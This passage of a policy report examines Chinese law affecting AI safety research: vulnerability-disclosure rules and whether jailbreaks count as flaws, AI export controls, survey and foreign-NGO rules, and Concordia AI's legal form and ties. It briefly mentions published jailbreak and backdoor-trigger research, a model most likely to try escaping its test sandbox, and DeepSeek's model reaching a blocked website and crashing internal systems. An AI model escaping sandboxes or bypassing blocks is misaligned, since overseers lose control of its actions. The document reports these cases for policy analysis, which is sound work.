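- She can't publish tools made for exploiting the flaw, or details of flaws in systems that an operator is using.
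- She can't deliberately exaggerate the danger.
- She can't give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organization or person except the product's maker.

In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The exception for makers allowed this disclosure, but Chinese media reported the next month that the industry ministry had suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

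### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The 2021 rules on security flaws in network products don't mention AI models. If a researcher finds a prompt that makes a Chinese chatbot explain how to attack a waterworks, she has to work out whether the chatbot counts as a network product and whether its answer counts as a flaw.

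The product test is the easier one. A model that people download is software, and Chinese databases already record flaws in AI programs. *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says one national database logged 111 vulnerabilities linked to OpenClaw, an AI agent, in two weeks of April 2026. But these were familiar software problems, ranging from access control errors to critical code issues, so they don't settle whether a harmful answer from the model itself would count as a vulnerability.

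A 2020 Chinese national standard defines a vulnerability as a defect or weak point that someone might exploit. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards fits that definition. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that Wang Lihong, a CAC official, also spoke of AI's "inherent vulnerability" and of small changes to an input causing errors. Her remarks and the standard both allow a broad reading of "vulnerability", but neither applies the 2021 rules to jailbreaks.

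Chinese researchers' publications suggest a narrower reading. Concordia AI listed several openly published attacks in 2024. One Tsinghua group used a simulated team of chatbots to break the safeguards of systems made of several AI agents, and researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted hidden triggers in shopping agents. If officials treated every such method as an unpatched flaw, these papers probably could not have been published. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if someone published a working attack on a Chinese product that a ministry uses. Some of the attacks on Concordia AI's list targeted foreign models, including Google's Bard.

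A dangerous-capability result is less likely to fall under the rules, because it measures what a model can do, such as writing an attack program, and a high score is not a defect in the product. Chinese companies publish such results about Chinese models. Colville describes a September 2026 paper in which an Alibaba unit found that, of the models it tested, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, the closed environment used for tests. DeepSeek reported that its own model had reached an outside website despite a block and had brought down internal systems.

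The legal position changes when a capability test finds real flaws in other people's software, because each one is an ordinary vulnerability. Z.ai listed such flaws in a ledger that later disappeared from its website. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the total as 2,436, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that more than 1,000 were of high or critical severity. Z.ai said it had listed only flaws that were already public. If so, the ban on giving undisclosed flaws to foreigners did not apply, and the ledger's removal is poor evidence of what the rules forbid.

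| What the author publishes | Do the 2021 rules apply? |
|---|---|
| A model's average score on a set of jailbreak tests | Probably not, since it reveals no usable flaw |
| A general method of attack, tried on several models | Probably not, judging by what Chinese researchers publish |
| A working prompt against a named Chinese chatbot, before a fix | Unclear |
| A prompt that lets an outsider take over an agent's files | Probably, since it works like an ordinary software flaw |
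| A new flaw that a model found in other software | Yes |

If the author's prompt counts as a vulnerability, emailing a draft that contains it to a co-author in London before publication could break the rule on sharing vulnerabilities with foreigners, though sending it to the developer would not. Her safest course is to warn the developer, wait for a fix and publish the score without the prompt. Many researchers in London would do something similar to avoid helping attackers, so readers can infer little about legal pressure from a report that leaves out its working prompts.

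Publishing a poor score for a Chinese model can be unwelcome even when it is legal. Wang accused unnamed countries of producing "misleading test reports" to discredit other countries' AI. Foreign testers have less to fear. For example, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured how well Z.ai's GLM-5.2 turns known flaws into working attacks.

### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Comments were due by 15 November, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an alert from the law firm Akin. The entries were still a draft when Akin published the alert on 20 November, but companies had been required to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

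Several entries overlap with safety research. The draft would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and evades detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists escaping sandboxes and self-replication among the abilities in this entry. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that exceeds certain benchmarks would need an export licence. A safety team might build either kind of system to study it.

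The controls would exempt AI technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A test result does not by itself transfer technology. The registration rule covers sales and licences of technology and changes in who controls it. As written, the rule does not apply to publishing a report, although the commerce ministry can add other activities to it.

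The rules are less clear about the first release of a new tool. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an American newsletter's close reading of the draft, notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-sourcing. For technologies that need a licence, the ministry has suggested automatic approval for open-source releases and some joint research with foreigners. Akin mentions no such route for banned technologies. A Beijing team that wanted to send a London laboratory an unpublished system for testing self-replication therefore couldn't be sure the rules allowed it, at least if the system met the thresholds.

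Foreign evaluators could still question a restricted model through its developer's online service, which the ministry says is outside the controls. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. A developer would probably need a licence to give a foreign safety institute the unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the model met the thresholds. These include a size of two trillion parameters and a world top-ten ranking on any of several measures. ChinaTalk found that one of these measures is "safety performance", so a good safety ranking could help bring a model under the export controls.

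The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that they were "not the end of open weight". Colville also expects open releases to continue, with officials mainly monitoring them, but he notes that the ministries could later use the same system to delay or block one.

The supply-chain rules are less closely related to AI safety. A Shenzhen government trade bulletin of 29 June 2026 lists new commerce ministry measures on supply-chain security investigations. Their title suggests that they cover official investigations, not model testing. Researchers who trace where laboratories buy their chips have more reason to seek advice before starting, because their work is closer to supply-chain security.

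### Surveys with a foreign connection

China's National Bureau of Statistics issued its measures on foreign-related surveys in October 2004. Under these measures, social surveys include interviews and observation as well as questionnaires. A survey is foreign-related if a foreign body commissions, funds or takes part in it, or will receive the results. Foreign organizations can't run such surveys in China themselves and must use an agency with a Chinese licence. Officials must also approve a social survey, including its questionnaire, before it begins.

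The measures would plainly apply if a London foundation paid a Beijing organization to ask 2,000 people about AI risk, and they might also apply to foreign-funded interviews with 20 engineers. It is less clear whether they apply when a Chinese organization pays for its own poll and posts the results in English, because the measures don't specify whether publishing results openly counts as giving them to a foreign body. An author who only summarises somebody else's poll is not conducting a survey.

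Officials interpreted "survey" broadly in the case of Mintz Group, an American firm that checks the background of companies and people for clients. Police raided its Beijing office in March 2023 and detained five Chinese employees. That July, the city's statistics bureau found that Mintz had carried out 37 foreign-related investigations without approval between March 2019 and July 2022. The bureau confiscated about 5.3 million yuan of income and fined the firm the same amount, for a total of about $1.5 million. Mintz's commercial research differs from a policy report, but it wasn't polling the public either, so researchers who rely on interviews can't assume that the measures don't apply to them.

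### Why the polls on AI risk are poor

Concordia AI concluded in 2024 that no available Chinese poll on AI had a fully representative sample, and that the polls on frontier risks were "not at all representative". It found only one new relevant poll in six months, conducted in March 2024 by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. In that poll, 63 per cent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and the poll did not make clear what "loss of control" meant. Concordia AI still reported that the public seemed to think the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, but advised treating this with caution.

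The survey measures are a poor explanation for the skewed sample in The Paper's poll, because a Chinese outlet asking Chinese readers has no obvious need for foreign-survey approval. The measures also do not keep out all foreign pollsters. Ipsos, a French company, included China in a 28-country survey on AI published in 2022, though it cautioned that its online respondents there were more urban, educated and affluent than the general population.

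Cost explains the lack of good national polls on AI safety better than the survey rules do. Good national samples are possible in China, where Renmin University in Beijing has run a large household survey since 2003, but visiting thousands of homes is expensive. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that money is the main bottleneck for AI safety work in China and that independent groups have almost none. The law makes this worse, because a foreign funder of a proper poll would need a licensed agency and an approved questionnaire. If officials had rejected an application or struck out a question, that would be evidence that the law had done more than add to the cost, but Concordia AI's discussion of the polls mentions neither.

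## Legal status, funding and reliance on official partners

A research group in China needs legal status before it can open a bank account or sign a lease. The type of legal status determines which officials supervise the group and who can close it. A separate law, which the police enforce, limits what the group can accept from foreign donors. A small group can therefore depend on official goodwill even if it receives nothing from the state.

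### The legal forms open to a research group

The closest Chinese equivalent to a nonprofit is a "social organization" (社会组织). A 2016 policy from the general offices of the party and the State Council lists three kinds: membership associations, foundations and social service organizations. A think tank can take any of these forms.

A social organization usually answers to both the civil affairs department, which registers it, and a supervising unit, which must agree to sponsor it before it can register and then oversees its work. The supervising unit is normally a government department or official body in the same field. Sponsors take on political risk and get little in return, so a group with no official contacts may never find one. A 2016 policy lets some groups register without a sponsor, including those that do academic work in natural science and engineering. This might cover a group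 that tests models, but probably not one that comments on government policy.

A university institute does not need to find a sponsor because it is part of the university, which employs its staff and can merge or close it. Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences* lists a Center for AI Safety and Governance, which studies how to prevent risks from the most advanced AI. The university also tasks it with "safeguarding the healthy growth of China's AI sector".

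State institutes such as CAICT are public institutions. A ministry or other state body oversees them, appoints their leaders and can reorganize them. Their researchers may see drafts and test results that outsiders can't, but they need their superiors' approval to publish anything sensitive.

A company is the easiest legal form to set up. It registers with the market regulator, needs no sponsor for ordinary consulting, and can sell reports and advice. It can't raise donations from the public as a charity, and operating like a nonprofit is risky because the civil affairs authorities can ban any group that acts as a social organization without registering as one.

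| Form | What it permits | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Social organization | Nonprofit research, grants, paid services | Civil affairs department; a sponsor can also withdraw |
| University institute | Academic research, teaching, foreign academic exchange | The university |
| State institute | Research and testing for government, often with inside access | The ministry or other parent body |
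| Company | Paid research and advice | Market regulator; civil affairs can ban unregistered nonprofit activity |

### What the state wants from think tanks

In January 2015 the party and government issued a plan for "new types of think tanks with Chinese characteristics". Its stated purpose was to improve the system that advises policymakers, according to DigiChina's translation, *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015). That December the authorities named 25 institutions for a pilot scheme of elite national think tanks, according to Tsinghua University's *2018 清华大学智库大数据报告*.

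Guidance followed in May 2017 for "social think tanks", which are run by domestic groups outside the state. In *Social think tanks earn recognition*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, Chen (2017) wrote that the government was finally recognizing organizations it had once marginalized. The government promised both policies to help them grow and tighter management, and foreigners working for them might get public health insurance. China Development Brief's *Chinese government issues new policy on think tanks* lists the departments behind the document, which include the Ministry of Civil Affairs, the party's propaganda department, the police ministry and the National Bureau of Statistics. Under the guidance, social think tanks still had to register and have a supervising unit.

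In 2018, Chongqing's civil affairs bureau and eight other city bodies issued rules stating that the purpose of social think tanks was to serve the decisions of the party and government. The rules' first principle was party leadership, which was meant to keep the think tanks on the correct political course. A think tank under such rules can still tell officials that a policy is failing, since useful advice often involves criticism. It would have much more trouble arguing in public that the party should not be deciding the policy.

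The guidance covers registered social organizations, so it does not apply to a consulting company that publishes research. Such a company needs no supervising unit, but it also lacks the official standing that the guidance offers.

### The closure of Unirule

The Unirule Institute of Economics was one of China's best-known independent think tanks. Mao Yushi, Sheng Hong and other liberal economists founded it in Beijing in 1993, and for more than two decades it argued for free markets and against the privileges of state-owned companies. It did part of its work through a consulting company.

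The authorities closed Unirule in stages. In January 2017 Beijing's internet regulator shut its website and social media accounts. In July 2018 the company leasing Unirule its offices welded the door shut while staff were inside, which Unirule's leaders blamed on official pressure. Later that month the institute published an essay in which Xu Zhangrun, a law professor at Tsinghua, attacked the removal of the limit on presidential terms. In October the authorities revoked the consulting company's business licence, and in November border officers stopped Sheng from flying to a conference at Harvard, citing national security. Unirule announced in August 2019 that it would close, after district officials declared it unregistered and unauthorized.

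Each office used an ordinary administrative power, and none of these steps required a criminal trial. The last office treated an institute that had worked openly for 26 years as an organization with no right to exist. Officials had tolerated Unirule for most of that time despite its weak registration, but that weakness made the institute easy to close once they stopped tolerating it. Xu's post at Tsinghua didn't protect him. The university suspended him in 2019 and dismissed him in 2020.

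Unirule and its writers questioned how the party runs the economy and the country. Concordia AI is in a much safer position because it works on a risk that China's leaders say they want to control. Unirule's case is good evidence of what officials can do to an independent group, but it is little help in judging how likely they are to do the same to Concordia AI.

### Foreign money and the police

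China's legislature passed the Overseas NGO Law in April 2016 by 147 votes to one, with one abstention, and it took effect on 1 January 2017. NPC Observer's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Managing the Activities* names the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, as the law's main drafter. The ministry and its provincial offices also register foreign groups. Previously, the Ministry of Civil Affairs oversaw foreign foundations.

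The Foreign NGO Law applies to nonprofits set up outside the mainland, including in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The official registration guide, available on the American online magazine ChinaFile, mentions foundations and think tanks by name. Organizations covered by the law may work in fields such as economics, education, science and health. They must not endanger national security or harm China's national interests, and they cannot carry out or fund political activities, according to ChinaFile's *What is the Foreign NGO Law*. The law doesn't define "political", so a foreign funder can't be certain that a project comparing Chinese and American AI regulation is allowed.

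A foreign group can work on the mainland in two legal ways:

- It can register a representative office. It must have existed and been active abroad for at least two years, find a Chinese supervising unit from an official list, and then apply to the police.
- It can run a temporary activity for up to a year with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a state body, an official "people's organization", a public institution or a registered social organization. It must obtain any approvals the project needs and file the plan with the police at least 15 days before the start.

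A foreign group that has neither registered nor filed under China's foreign NGO law may not operate on the mainland. Under Article 9, in ChinaFile's bilingual text, it also may not commission or finance any organization or person there to carry out activities, openly or in disguise. Article 32 bars the Chinese side from accepting the money. Police can confiscate illegal funds and, in serious cases, detain those responsible for up to ten days. A Chinese recipient that knew the foreign group had not registered or filed faces the same penalties.

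A London foundation with no office in China could not simply grant a Beijing consultancy £200,000 to study how Chinese companies report AI accidents. It could file a temporary activity, but the consultancy is a company, and companies are not permitted partners, so the foundation would need to bring in a university or a registered nonprofit. Calling the grant a consulting fee might not help, because the law also forbids disguised financing. The Chinese law would not apply if the foundation paid a sister office in Singapore to study Singapore's AI rules. But if that office used the money for interviews in Beijing, the police could treat it as the same grant sent indirectly.

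China's Overseas NGO Law covers foreign nonprofits, so a foreign charity that wants to pay a small Beijing policy group has to register or file with the police. A foreign business can buy advice from a Beijing consultancy without registering under the law. Article 53 leaves exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research bodies in natural science and engineering, to other rules, so researchers at Oxford and Tsinghua can write a paper on jailbreaks together without filing it under this law.

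### Concordia AI's form and funding

Concordia AI's own descriptions do not establish its legal form. In its 2024 report, it called itself "a certified social enterprise based in Beijing" and the only one in China focused on AI safety and governance. Tse called it an "independent social enterprise" on The Cognitive Revolution. The George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations called it a "Beijing-based startup" in a biography of Tse. Certifiers in China have accepted both companies and registered nonprofits as social enterprises, so the certification does not establish Concordia AI's legal form, and neither has any public registry entry.

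Concordia AI seems more likely to be a company, given its consulting income and the word "startup". This is only an inference, because registered social service organizations can also charge for their work. Concordia AI could settle this by publishing the 18-character registration code that every legal entity in China has. The code starts with 9 for organizations registered with the market regulator and 5 for those registered with civil affairs.

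What a reader should worry about depends on Concordia AI's legal status. If it is a social organization, it probably has an official sponsor with a say over its work. If it is a company, it has no such sponsor but may find it hard to receive foreign grants, which would make it rely more on client fees.

Concordia AI states on the conflict-of-interest page of its 2024 report that it is not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. It has received consulting fees from "various companies in mainland China, Hong Kong, and Singapore", and says that none of these arrangements was related to creating the report. It believes its findings are objective and discloses the potential conflict so that readers can judge.

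The disclosure is useful because few readers would otherwise have known about the fees. It leaves several things open:

- It names no clients, so a reader can't tell whether any of the companies that the report assesses were paying its authors.
- It gives no amounts. A client that provides half of an organization's income has far more influence than one that paid for a single workshop.
- It does not say whether any of the companies were state-owned. Fees from such a company would not normally count as government funding, but they would still come from a body that the state controls.
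- It does not mention grants from foundations or individuals, either to report them or to rule them out.

The statement also dates from May 2024 and may not hold for the 2025 and 2026 editions, because by late 2025 Concordia AI was also helping AI companies with their safety frameworks. An equally good disclosure for those years would need to say who paid for that work. Readers of a later edition can check whether it has its own funding statement and compare it with the 2024 one. If it has none, they can ask Concordia AI for its main sources of income and the names of any clients among the companies it assesses. A refusal would not show that anything was wrong, since consultancies often promise their clients confidentiality, but readers could not then rule out a conflict of interest.

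### What the official ties bring, and what they put at risk

Concordia AI says it has no government affiliation, but it works through bodies that the government runs or supervises. It served as deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, which is overseen by four central government departments and works closely with CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that in December 2024 the alliance published safety commitments by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. A seat on the committee gives Concordia AI regular contact with the people at these companies who are responsible for carrying out the commitments. But when Concordia AI reports on whether companies kept them, it is assessing a project of an alliance it has advised. The alliance could appoint another expert if it disliked the assessment.

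Seats on national standards committees also bring both access and restrictions. Members can learn what a standard will require, and who objected to it, months before the public does. They can also push for the text to cover severe risks. But some of what they hear may be confidential or count as a work secret for the officials in the room, so members may be less free to write about a draft than outsiders who haven't seen it.

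According to GovAI, Tse himself also advises the World AI Conference, sits on the alliance's safety committee as an expert member, and serves as an AI expert at the national think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, an official body for scientists. Such posts are ordinary for a policy specialist in Beijing. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are "quite intertwined", and that work on national policy and standards might set Concordia AI apart from similar groups in the West.

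Concordia AI's most important partner for the content of its work is Shanghai AI Laboratory, which it classes as state-backed. The two published their framework for managing severe risks in July 2025, along with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers called this a significant step for China, where researchers had previously done little on risks such as strategic deception by models. It also noted that the laboratory had used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute. Without the partnership, Concordia AI could hardly have gained the same influence over a major developer's safety methods.

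The laboratory's director also chairs the new national working group on AI safety standards, whose vice-chairs come from the police and the national computer emergency centre, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A public quarrel with the laboratory could therefore harm Concordia AI beyond the loss of one research partner. There is no sign that the laboratory has threatened Concordia AI with such harm. In 2024, Concordia AI judged that three developers, including the laboratory, were making inadequate efforts on the gravest risks, but this criticism did not prevent its partnership with the laboratory a year later.

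Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference depends more directly on political approval. The conference's organizers could give the slot to someone else the following year without explaining why. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) says the conference has "strong political backing", and Premier Li Qiang opened it in 2025. Xi Jinping attended in 2026, when speakers at Concordia AI's forum included the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue Lan, the cabinet adviser at Tsinghua, and foreign experts. Through the forum, Concordia AI's staff meet people whom most foreign researchers never meet.

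The companies that pay the consultancy for advice also give it knowledge of how firms handle safety internally. They can stop paying, which puts pressure on the consultancy. A London consultancy that rated its own clients would face the same pressure, but a client in Beijing may also have close ties to regulators on whom the consultancy depends. A London firm would have less reason to fear this.

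Concordia AI's office in Singapore reduces some of these risks. It can meet foreign partners there, do research on Singapore and perhaps receive money that would be difficult to bring into the mainland. It has published a separate report on AI safety in Singapore. However, its Beijing staff remain subject to Chinese law, and it could not move its committee seats or its place at the Shanghai conference to Singapore. If it lost its standing in Beijing, it would still exist, but its reports would lose much of their value.

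#### The case for insiders

Concordia AI argues that its work within China puts it in a unique position to understand AI safety there. This is a good argument, because Chinese policy often passes through informal advice before it appears in a document. Singer and colleagues found that academics often serve as the main channels for policy ideas, and someone who attends meetings with these academics can tell which proposals have support and which interest only one professor. Singer and colleagues could not determine CnAISDA's exact tie to the government, even after dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language sources.

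Good contacts in China don't always enable an organization to check a company's claims. In December 2023 a senior vice president of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, claimed that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. Concordia AI reported in 2024 that nobody could independently verify the figure. It found partial support in a published standard whose lead authors were Ant Group employees, but researchers outside China could have read that document too.

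Official contacts are most useful when they lead an author to something readers can check, such as an obscure policy document or an explanation of which committee wrote it. When the author offers only a judgement, such as that officials are becoming more worried about loss of control, the same contacts make the judgement better informed but also give the author more reason to be polite. A reader abroad can't tell from the sentence how much each effect shaped it. But a foreign author with no contacts is not a neutral substitute, because that author may be wrong for lack of information and may also have donors or a government audience to please.

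### Why most of the work is in universities

Much of the Western AI safety field grew out of small charities, where a few people with a wealthy donor could spend years on an unusual idea without asking anyone's permission. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that China has no comparable nonprofit sector and that the equivalent work happens in universities. The host spent two weeks there in July 2026 and talked to researchers, company leaders and residents. He kept his sources anonymous, so nobody can check the conversations, but most of the key research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024 were also in universities.

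The law helps explain why AI safety work in China tends to happen in universities rather than independent charities. A university institute needs no sponsor of its own, pays its staff from an existing budget and can work with foreign universities without falling under the Overseas NGO Law. A new policy charity needs a sponsor, and its most likely foreign donors must go through the police to fund it. Funding is a separate obstacle, because a charity that managed to register would still need Chinese donors who cared about AI safety. Universities also already had China's best machine-learning researchers, and technical safety research needs students and computing power more than it needs a charity's freedom.

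Universities are building on this advantage. The Cognitive Revolution's host attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026. The hub's founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing. Speakers named two centres that house safety researchers, Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, as models. The hub plans to send students abroad and bring in foreign residents. It could give Chinese researchers some of what nonprofits provide in the West, though inside an institution under party leadership.

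The arrangement probably affects which questions people ask. A professor can build a career on papers about deception by models, but has less to gain from a report that ranks Chinese companies by the promises they have broken. When the host asked one professor whether colleagues read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about the race to build superhuman AI, the professor said it was "too political". One conversation can't show what the whole field thinks, but the reaction is plausible from someone employed by a public university. A small charity with a private donor would have less reason to share it.

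Concordia AI fills part of the gap. If officials or clients persuaded it to drop a subject, probably no independent Chinese charity of similar standing would take up that subject.

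## How enforcement works and how authors respond to it

Chinese law lets officials punish far more writing than they do. An author in Beijing therefore can't tell from the statutes which sentences will get her in trouble. She has to guess from other people's cases, rumours and what colleagues tell her, and she has good reasons to guess cautiously.

### Selective cases and quiet warnings

Officials often act against one person and ignore others who have done the same thing. In 2001 they arrested two sociologists on research trips to China and accused them of spying by collecting "internal" documents. The two were Gao Zhan, a legal resident of the United States, and Li Shaomin, a US citizen. Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, discussed the arrests in a 2002 essay carried by ChinaFile, noting that bookstores openly sold some documents of this kind and that many scholars collected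 them without trouble. When Li asked his captors why they had arrested him, they said he knew the reason himself.

The limits also change over time. Link wrote in 2002 that people could say nearly anything in private. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a government think tank, after he apparently made disparaging remarks in a private WeChat group. He had worked there for more than 20 years, according to the Taipei Times (2024), and his remarks may have concerned Xi Jinping. According to the online journal China Heritage, many writers became skilled at working close to the limits of what was allowed under Xi's two predecessors, but have found the pressure under Xi almost intolerable. An author who relies on what her older colleagues got away with may therefore misjudge her own risk.

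Most warnings never reach the public. *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (Greitens and Truex, 2019) surveyed 562 China scholars working outside the mainland. Nine per cent said they had received a direct warning that their research was sensitive, and 12 per cent said a colleague had received one about their work. Local contacts usually passed on these warnings by word of mouth, which leaves no document for a reader to find. The scholar may not know whether a warning came from an official or a nervous colleague.

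### Why authors stop well short of the line

Link compared Chinese censorship to "a giant anaconda coiled in an overhead chandelier". The snake rarely moves, and the people underneath have to work out for themselves what is risky and how to avoid it. He contrasted this with the Soviet Union, which issued handbooks where editors could look up forbidden phrases.

In Link's account, the authorities keep accusations vague on purpose, because vagueness frightens more people. A scholar who doesn't know why the police arrested Gao Zhan can't rule out that it was for something she does too. After the arrests in 2001, one young professor cancelled a research trip to China. She studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907, and didn't think the subject was dangerous, but she didn't know what the authorities would consider dangerous. Vague criticism also makes a person careful about everything, since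 she can't tell which act offended officials. Interrogators can tell a suspect to confess without naming the crime, and so learn things they didn't know. A vague rule also lets leaders choose a target for private reasons and still claim to be enforcing the law.

A sensible author might cut far more than officials would punish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she is unsure about ten paragraphs and thinks each has a one-in-fifty chance of making her organization lose its official contacts. If the risks are independent, publishing all ten carries about an 18 per cent chance of losing those contacts. Cutting them only makes one report less detailed, so she cuts all ten, even though they would probably have caused no trouble. A reader who noticed the gap and concluded that the state had banned ten subjects would be wrong.

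Authors base such estimates partly on stories. Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid called these "control parables" in *Amplifying Silence* (2012). *Week 13*, a set of university course notes, quotes their definition of the term as "stories about transgression that counsel caution and restrict political possibilities". People speculate about why somebody got into trouble, and their listeners turn the speculation into a rule. After hearing about the fine on Mintz, for example, one Beijing researcher might stop interviewing people and another might avoid foreign clients, even if neither knows why officials chose Mintz.

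Such stories can also encourage people to take risks, because they help people judge what they can safely do when it is unclear what is allowed. When Concordia AI publishes poor safety scores for Chinese models and stays in business, other researchers in Beijing learn that they can probably do the same.

Over time, caution becomes a habit. Link noticed that he found it harder than he should have to contradict what Beijing called a fundamental principle, and he thought scholars might not always be aware of such effects. An author may therefore truthfully say that nobody censors her and still avoid subjects she would have covered in London.

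### What censors delete

Criticism is often safer than an outsider would expect, according to the best-known measurement of Chinese online censorship, *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). King, Pan and Roberts collected almost 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. Their software downloaded each post before the censors could reach it, then checked repeatedly whether it was still online. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a video game, and the researchers analysed a random 127,283 of them more closely. Censors had deleted about 13 per cent of posts overall.

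The researchers then identified the event behind each of 87 bursts of discussion. They compared the share of posts censors deleted during each burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. For events that might bring people together outside the state's control, such as protests, the share rose by an average of 27 percentage points. For government policies it fell by 1 point, and for other news it fell by 4. During protests and similar events, censors removed posts that supported the state as well as posts that attacked it.

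Some of the deleted posts had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed many posts about it. They also deleted posts supporting Chen Fei on a local website. Chen was an environmental campaigner who had the central government's support but also a record of organizing people. Censors also targeted pornography and criticism of censors, which were the two exceptions to the general pattern.

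If the same pattern holds for AI, censors are much less likely to delete a statement that a company's model fails its safety tests than a call for people to gather outside the company's offices. Concordia AI writes for officials and specialists, and an English report with charts of test scores is unlikely to start a protest.

But the study measured only the deletion of posts, and King and colleagues acknowledged that their method missed self-censorship and the effects of arrests and threats. They thought the discussions they could not see were probably the ones the government cared about most. Their data come from before Xi took power and cover bloggers rather than organizations. A blogger can replace a deleted post, but Concordia AI could lose committee seats, clients and its forum in Shanghai even if censors deleted nothing it published.

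Scholars also disagree about the explanation. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, contrasts King and colleagues' account with other scholars' argument that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. A report that official safety checks had failed might threaten the party's legitimacy without mobilizing anyone.

Recent cases involving AI fit the collective-action explanation poorly. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, says that the state has censored calls to allow foreign AI tools, articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island", and warnings that AI will lower the quality of creative work. None of these subjects seems likely to cause street protests. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later criticised a proposed national online identification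 system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media published attacks on her.

Wang gives examples rather than rates, so she does not show how often censors delete criticism of AI. She also reports that people can publicly discuss job losses and scams, especially if they present these as matters of responsible governance. Calls to organize are probably still more dangerous than criticism, but King and colleagues' results do not show that a Beijing policy group can safely criticize the government's use of AI.

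### What scholars say about their own caution

In May 2018, Greitens and Truex emailed a survey to 1,967 social scientists who studied China from North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Hong Kong, and 28.6 per cent completed it. About 9 per cent of respondents said that Chinese authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. About 5 per cent reported difficulty getting a visa, and only 12 people believed that China had banned them. Of those who used archives, 26 per cent had been unable to see material they asked for.

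More respondents feared trouble than had experienced it. Although 57 per cent reported no repressive experience of any kind, 67 per cent considered their research somewhat or very sensitive. *Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War*, a later survey of university teachers, found a similar gap between fear and experience and did not treat the fear as irrational. Its first explanation, like Link's, is that people police themselves when they don't know where the limit is.

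About 70 per cent of Greitens and Truex's respondents agreed that self-censorship was a problem in their field, and 7 per cent disagreed. It would be easy to misread this as the share of scholars who censor themselves, but the question was about the field as a whole. The survey also asked what respondents had done to manage the sensitivity of their own projects:

| Response to a sensitive project | All respondents | Chinese citizens | Other nationalities |
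|---|---|---|---|
| Described it differently in China | 48.9% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Moved its focus to something less sensitive | 23.7% | 34.7% | 22.1% |
| Decided not to pursue it | 15.5% | 14.4% | 15.6% |
| Published it anonymously | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

A scholar who changes a project's focus or drops it affects what readers learn, but one who only describes it differently to an archivist may still publish the same work. Respondents who commented on the ethics of these choices objected to altering findings, but many thought it acceptable to choose words carefully in China or to stay out of public arguments. Several said they kept quiet to protect Chinese colleagues and interviewees. An author in Beijing might likewise leave out an engineer's account of an accident to protect the engineer, even if the author felt safe.

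Twenty per cent of these scholars called pressure from China very important to their research and publications, while 41 per cent said the same of the demands of promotion and tenure, and 35 per cent of funding.

The survey probably understates the pressure on an author in Beijing. The usual risk for a foreign scholar is losing access to China, but a resident can lose her job or her freedom, and her family lives there too. Greitens and Truex found that more vulnerable scholars, including junior ones, were somewhat more likely to adapt their work, though the differences were small. But residents also understand the limits better than visitors do. Respondents advised foreign researchers to ask Chinese colleagues where the boundaries lay. An author who knows a subject is safe has no need to avoid it. AI safety is also less sensitive than Tibet or Xinjiang, which some respondents studied. The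 survey's percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for Concordia AI.

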